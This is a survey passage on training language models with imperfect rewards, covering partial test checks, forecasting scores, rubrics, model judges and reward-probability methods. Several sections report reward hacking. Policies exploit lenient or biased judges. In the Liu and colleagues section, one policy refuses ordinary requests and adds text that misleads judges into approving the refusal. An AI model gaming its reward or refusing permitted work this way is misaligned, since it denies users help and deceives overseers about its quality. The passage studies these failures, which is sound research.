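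### Checks that can only prove failure

If a program fails a valid test, it contains an error. If it passes, it may still contain one. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this one-sided verifiability. They measured it by comparing partial checks with the true answers. These are their results for attempts by Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

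| Problems | Partial check | Wrong attempts that the check caught | Accepted attempts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Public tests | 89.2% | 24.0% |
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Rules on format and allowed values | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model looks for errors | 12.5% | 46.3% |

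In the first four rows, every rejected attempt was wrong. In the last row, 95.8% were.

The tests for CodeContests and TACO caught similar shares of wrong programs, but a program that passed was much less likely to be correct on TACO because its problems were harder for the model. The figures imply that about 94% of the model's attempts on TACO were wrong, compared with about 75% on CodeContests. Out of 1,000 attempts at TACO problems, around 113 wrong programs and only 62 correct ones would pass. If a model rarely solves a problem, passing even a fairly good test is therefore weak evidence that it has succeeded.

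Xu and colleagues suggest training a model to avoid rejected attempts without rewarding accepted ones. For each rejected attempt y, their method reduces

$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here π(y) is the attempt's current probability, π_ref(y) is its probability under a reference model, and c is the number of accepted attempts in a group of G. β controls how quickly the pressure fades as the attempt becomes less likely. If β is 1, the pressure falls to about 18% of its initial strength once the attempt is a tenth as likely as under the reference model.

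The factor c/G makes training more cautious on hard problems. It is 0.25 if two of eight attempts pass and zero if none pass. Without this factor, a model that kept failing would learn only what to avoid and might move from one kind of failure to another.

Across the five sets of problems, this method raised the share that Qwen3-4B solved within 16 attempts from 46.9% to 52.9%. GRPO, which rewarded every accepted attempt, raised it to 48.9%. With Qwen3-8B, the new method reached 52.1% and GRPO 48.3%, although GRPO did slightly better on the mathematics problems. This measure probably favours the new method, which keeps the model's attempts varied by not pushing it towards any particular solution. A user who wants one reliable answer might gain less.

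### Forecasts as delayed rewards

A forecast eventually gets a clear result, but this can take months. The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score,

$$(p-y)^2$$

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect an average score of 0.21. Saying 100% would average 0.30. The best strategy is therefore to report the probability one believes, and a score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

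*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative Brier score as the reward for a model with 14 billion parameters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement from training on outcomes at 5% to 10%, but warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% with too much training. One possible reason is memorization. Each event in the training data has only one outcome, so a model trained on the same event many times gets its best score by memorizing that outcome.

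Developers avoid the wait by training on events that are already over and hiding all information from after the forecast date. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) provides past events and an environment in which a model can attempt the same forecast repeatedly. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used *Forecast-Dojo* to train GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. These events took place after the model's release, so it could not have memorized their outcomes. The model forecast each event as of several earlier dates and could search only for articles available by each date. On average, each outcome provided rewards for forecasts from nearly four dates. These rewards aren't independent, because a surprising outcome lowers the rewards for all forecasts of that event.

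On 230 later events, many with more than two possible outcomes, the outcome the model rated most likely was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training. Its Brier score, which here adds the squared errors for all possible outcomes, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better). Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the untrained model.

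Ye and colleagues had to stop GRPO from dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which distorts probabilities, and kept only the comparison with the group's average. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 70%. The scores in the group are more than twice as spread out if the event doesn't happen as they are if it does, so dividing by the spread gives too little weight to the cases where it doesn't happen. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training then pushes the model towards a forecast of about 84%, and once it gets there, towards about 93%.

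Even a proper scoring rule can train a model to avoid guessing. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model on about 50,000 questions made from news articles, each requiring it to name the outcome and give a probability. With the Brier score alone as the reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4% and made its forecasts more accurate.

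A single outcome is also weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Someone who correctly gives an event a 70% chance will look wrong three times in ten. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalize what happened. A trainer can average out the luck in outcomes only by finding more events.

Physical measurements can also provide rewards. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) has a model predict how much faster a modified program will run on a graphics chip by choosing one of eight ranges, then compares its choice with the measured speedup. This works well because a computer can run and time the program automatically. An experiment with cells or patients could provide the same kind of reward, but each result would take much longer.

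### Outcomes that nobody can replay

A model can make thousands of forecasts about a past election because none of them changes the result. But advice to a candidate may affect who wins, and nobody can rerun the election to see what other advice would have done. Patel gives elections, court cases, new companies and day trading as examples of work that a data centre can't reproduce.

A Go program can compare two moves of similar strength over thousands of games, but an entrepreneur who chooses between two strategies with similar odds gets a single result, perhaps years later, that also depends on competitors, customers and luck. Even if everyone agrees that the company failed, the failure provides hardly any evidence about which decisions were bad.

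Karpathy expects AI to improve more slowly at such tasks, because a model has to learn them by imitation or by generalizing from other training. AI companies are betting that practice on enough checkable tasks will produce a model that can also run a business. Patel calls this an open question. He cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models trained on short texts may do worse on long ones, as a hint that the bet may fail. The remark is weak evidence about whether coding practice helps with business, and Patel admits he may be reading too much into it.

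He also suggests ways for a model to learn more from each real experience. A model might work with someone for a week and get a thumbs up at the end. Training could then teach it to make the same predictions it made with a record of that week, but without the record. This would give it feedback on every token, though the thumbs up would still be one person's opinion.

A more speculative idea is for the model to build its own simulator and practise in it. Patel estimates that EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games, would probably beat a human beginner after each had played a new game for two hours. But EfficientZero simulates dozens of games for every step it takes in the real one. A jury or market would be much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and a model could learn to exploit the simulation's errors.

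### Correct proofs and mathematical understanding

Even in mathematics, people want more than correctness. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, September 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

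Famous problems used to serve this goal well, because a solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists complain that AI companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up, a clear account of the new methods or credit to earlier work. They also say that supervisors often give students problems mainly to develop their skills, which a solution from an AI system does not do.

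Even if Lean correctly accepts all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, the proof may teach mathematicians little until someone explains it. Solving a famous problem was a good measure of understanding when a person had to understand the proof to write it, but it is a worse measure when a company can use a model to produce hundreds of results at once.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to it in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes over time. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups was already too long for any one mathematician to absorb fully. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret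 AI proofs in much the same way.

Nguyen may well be right that understanding can come after a proof, but someone still has to work it out, and a reward for correct proofs doesn't train a model to make that work easier. Developers could also reward short proofs, as AlphaProof's designers did, but the shortest proof is not necessarily the clearest. Understanding is nearly as hard to reward as the success of a business plan, because mathematicians may need years to find out whether an idea is useful elsewhere, and they may disagree about how much it explains.

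## Rubrics, model judges and other substitutes for an exact check

Developers also want models to improve at tasks that no program can mark right or wrong, such as giving medical advice. Training models on these tasks requires rewards that don't depend on an exact check.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical question about a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has dangerously acidic blood: how much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? In the reference answer, the full dose is 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but he should get only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause complications. A checker that only searched a response for the number 150 would ignore the explanation and the warnings, and might reject a response that sensibly gave a range.

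Developers have tried four ways around this:

| Method | In place of the reference answer | In place of the exact checker |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | A list of criteria for this question | A language model that marks each criterion |
| Judge without a rubric | Nothing, or other attempts for comparison | A language model that scores the whole response |
| Probability of a stored answer | The reference answer stays | The probability that the policy gives to that answer |
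| Transfer from other tasks | Answers to other questions, such as contest problems | An exact check on those other questions |

### Turning a rubric into a reward

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test with 5,000 medical conversations, but paying experts to do this for a whole training set is expensive. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science questions, with the reference answers in view. Another language model, the judge, then decides whether a response meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

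$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. An ordinary answer check is a rubric with one criterion.

The next table applies the bicarbonate rubric to two invented responses. The first briefly recommends the safe dose, with a reason and a warning. The second recommends giving all 780 mEq at once.

| Criterion | Weight | Safe response | Reckless response |
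|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Calls the acidosis severe and advises caution | 0.3 | no | no |
| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | yes | no |
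| **Reward** | | **0.49** | **0.32** |

The reckless response earns about two-thirds as much as the safe one because some criteria give credit for parts of the calculation that are correct regardless of the final dose.

In a second version, the judge uses the whole rubric to give the response a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall and required no tuning of the weights. On HealthBench, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric. But GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded this test, so a model that had only learned to write responses GPT-4o-mini rates highly would also have scored well. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers, the gain was 7%.

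A smaller experiment, with training questions from HealthBench itself, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

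A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beats ratings with a reference answer, but the difference here is 0.3 points.

Some reference answers contain too little information to support a rubric. One science question asks how well boric acid dissolves in ethanol and in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (presumably emulsifiers) affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. A model generated seven criteria from that sentence, including one that requires an explanation of immulcifiers. Most of the reward for this question therefore depends on criteria that the model added.

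Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which combining checked rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. Other researchers use rubrics to penalize spurious steps in mathematical solutions, which an answer check would miss.

### When the judge misapplies a criterion

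*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini had also supplied the rewards for *Rubrics as Rewards*. A panel of three frontier models, which took no part in training, agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 82.9% of medical criteria and with GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the training judge's newly accepted criteria all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

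A rising share of wrong credits doesn't prove that the model was getting better at fooling the judge, because the share also rises when real progress slows. If 39 of 100 new credits are wrong in one period, and a later period has the same 39 wrong credits but only 21 correct ones, the share goes from 39% to 65%. But there is separate evidence that training with the weak judge did harm. Its rewards kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving.

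In 36% of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the response met only part of a compound criterion. In most of the others, the judge inferred a claim that the response never made, or accepted a less precise statement on the same topic. Two such errors could reverse the order of the two bicarbonate responses. If the reckless response shows its calculation but omits the lower dose, and calls the acidosis severe but doesn't advise caution, a lenient judge may mark both criteria as met. The reckless response's reward would then rise from 0.32 to 0.51, above the safe response's 0.49.

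*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score J for a response y as a sum of three parts:

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

The first part is the response's real quality, B is the effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, and ε is noise. Reward hacking means that the average of B grows during training. A judge that is equally lenient towards every response does no harm under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses similar reasoning to detect reward hacking, regularly scoring the policy's responses with both the training judge and a stronger one. A widening gap between the scores is a warning sign of reward hacking, whereas a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient.

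Scoring with several frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a test that uses only the policy. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its instructions, and the test measures how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

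### When the criteria miss what matters

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse responses if the rubric is incomplete. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with the strong judge, the panel compared its responses with those from before training. The three panel models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model's responses 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

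The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria that reward it for being accurate or leaving something out. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, while the share it met of the second kind fell slightly. The bicarbonate rubric has the same imbalance, since no criterion penalizes an invented side effect or lengthy background. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every false statement it might make. Gunjal and colleagues included pitfalls in their rubrics, but removing them left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes to warn against.

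The panel's opinion without a rubric is also an imperfect standard, and it may undervalue thorough answers. HealthBench can't resolve this question, because 76.1% of the weight in its physician-written rubrics also rewards answers for including something. Some of the HealthBench gains in both studies may therefore reflect fuller answers rather than better advice. Incomplete rubrics are less harmful than wrong ones. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, leaving out criteria lowered scores gradually, while reversing their meaning cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9.

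### Judges without a rubric

A developer can also let the judge work out what makes a response good. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) calls its version RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. The judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, which the reward models in RLHF don't do.

The researchers trained the judge first. The policy, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each problem in a mathematics set, and a large model labelled each answer right or wrong. The judge, with 32 billion parameters, received a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label, so its training task was also checkable. They then stopped training the judge and used its scores to train the policy on 3,000 other problems without reference answers.

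| Source of the reward | Average accuracy on five contests |
|---|---|
| Before training | 35.2% |
| Best conventional reward model | 36.1% |
| The policy as its own judge | 38.8% |
| Rule checker with reference answers, on easily checked problems | 39.6% |
| 32-billion-parameter judge, untrained | 41.9% |
| 32-billion-parameter judge, trained | 43.4% |

The judge had no reference answers, yet the policy it trained beat the one trained with an exact check. The judge could also penalize faulty steps, which the exact check ignores. But it was about 19 times larger than the policy and could probably solve many of the problems itself. The developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use as a judge. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the small model to judge its own answers, the policy did no better than with an untrained copy as judge.

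Open-ended requests had no clear right or wrong answers for training the judge, so the researchers had an untrained copy of the policy rate pairs of the policy's attempts at 1,000 ordinary chat prompts. For the bicarbonate question, this judge would rate two responses at a time from 0 to 10. With eight responses and every pair judged in both orders, each response's reward would be the average of 14 ratings. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness in which GPT-4o picked the winners, the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 43.9%, compared with 43.0% for the best conventional reward model.

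*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust such win rates. The researchers treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to agree with it, and used those judges to train policies. When the judges gave scores without reasoning, the policies earned nearly perfect rewards while GPT-OSS-120B's ratings of them kept falling. Rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B made these judges more accurate but did not prevent the decline.

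With judges that reasoned first, the ratings from GPT-OSS-120B rose as well. One policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, and ranked above DeepSeek-R1. When the researchers read its outputs, they found that the model was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judges into approving of the refusal. Asked about the bicarbonate dose, such a model might recommend nothing and still receive a top rating. The researchers found this strategy throughout the more than 100 outputs they inspected, and GPT-OSS-120B continued to rate such outputs highly after they rewrote its instructions several times.

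The reasoning judges were trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, so they may miss the same flaws it does. That can't explain why GPT-4.1 also failed to detect the trick, since it had no part in the training. A stronger judge from another company can help detect reward hacking, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, but a favorable judgment from it doesn't rule hacking out. The mathematics results for RLLM avoid this problem because the contests have known answers.

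Karpathy's objection to RLHF applies to rubrics and model judges too, because the reward still depends on what a judge approves. His estimate that such training goes wrong after a few hundred or a few thousand steps fits the later experiments well. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers planted eight biases in their judges, and the policies exploited six after 68 to 478 steps. Most of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained with reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores jumped. Still, a rubric is a better "vibe check" than a single number from a reward model, because a developer can read it, see which criterion went wrong and correct it.

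### The probability of a stored answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reference answer but removes the judge. Its method, VeriFree, has the policy write its reasoning and stops it before the final answer. A program then inserts the reference answer, such as "150 mEq", and calculates the probability the policy assigns to it after that reasoning, which serves as the reward.

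If only one string of characters counts as correct, this equals the average reward from an exact-match check. Let x be the question, z the reasoning, y the answer that the policy would write next, and y* the stored answer. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{match}] = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}[y=y^*] = \pi(y^*\mid x,z)$$

Every answer except y* contributes zero to the sum, which leaves only the probability of y*. If y* is "150 mEq" and the policy writes it 40% of the time after a given piece of reasoning, an exact-match check gives a reward of 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. VeriFree gives 0.4 every time, which is the same average without the randomness of sampling an answer.

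The equality fails when an answer has several correct forms. Suppose that, after one piece of reasoning, the policy would write "150 mEq" 40% of the time, "150 milliequivalents" 35%, "three 50-mEq ampoules" 15% and a wrong dose 10%. The policy would be right 90% of the time, but the reasoning would earn a reward of only 0.4. Worse reasoning that leads to "150 mEq" half the time and a wrong dose otherwise would earn 0.5. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers in an experiment on mathematics, accuracy rose only slightly, but mathematical answers vary much less in form than medical advice does.

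Using the probability of the reference text as the reward works less well for longer texts, because that probability shrinks with each added token. If the policy gives each token of a 100-token paragraph a probability of 90%, the whole paragraph has a probability of about 0.003%. Zhou and colleagues used only answers shorter than seven tokens. A variant called RLPR averages the token probabilities instead, so this paragraph would score 0.9. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, RLPR's reward ranks a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule checker and 69% for a model checker. Rewards based on the reference text's probability still undervalue correct paraphrases.

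VeriFree also trains the model to write the stored answer, but weights this training by the probability the model assigns to that answer given its reasoning. Without the weighting, if the stored answer were six, a model whose reasoning ends with seven apples would learn to answer "six".

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects without a model to check the answers. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.9% when a small model checked the answers. This suggests that a developer may not need a judge for questions with short answers, but it is little evidence about advice that takes a page to give.

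### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

Developers would not need any of these substitutes if practice on checkable tasks also made models better at open ones. A model could then learn from contest problems and answer the doctor's bicarbonate question without training on others like it.

Skills carry over from one checkable task to another. VeriFree improved mathematics scores even when Zhou and colleagues removed all mathematics from the training data. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model trained on mathematics problems with checked answers gained 24.4 points on HumanEval, a programming test, although its training included almost no programming. Training with a reward model on chat prompts produced nearly the same gain, 23.8 points.

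The form of the training questions also matters. Aggarwal and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on questions about the same subjects but with different kinds of answer. The copy trained on multiple-choice questions scored 29.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, while the copy trained to derive formulas and other mathematical objects scored 43.6%. The researchers suspect that the first copy learned to reason backwards from the options. A model may therefore learn little that is useful elsewhere if it can earn the reward by a shortcut.

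Transfer to open-ended tasks looks much weaker. In *Where and What to Reward?*, models with almost the same accuracy on checkable tests differed widely in their performance on open requests. After an adjustment for length and formatting, the model trained with a reward model on chat prompts scored 77.0 on Arena-Hard, and the one trained on checked mathematics scored 62.8. Since a language model also judges Arena-Hard, part of this gap may come from biases that the judge and the reward model share. The result still suggests that good mathematical reasoning doesn't automatically produce good answers to open questions. In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* still described the extent of transfer as "actively debated".

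METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on those with checkable answers. This counts against a strict reading of Toby Ord's guess that reinforcement learning brings little improvement outside the tasks used in training. But companies also train their models with judges and rubrics, so the improvement on hard-to-score tasks may not be transfer from checkable ones. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, where models get a great deal of checkable practice. Progress on them therefore does little to answer Dwarkesh Patel's doubt about whether such practice can teach a model to run a business.
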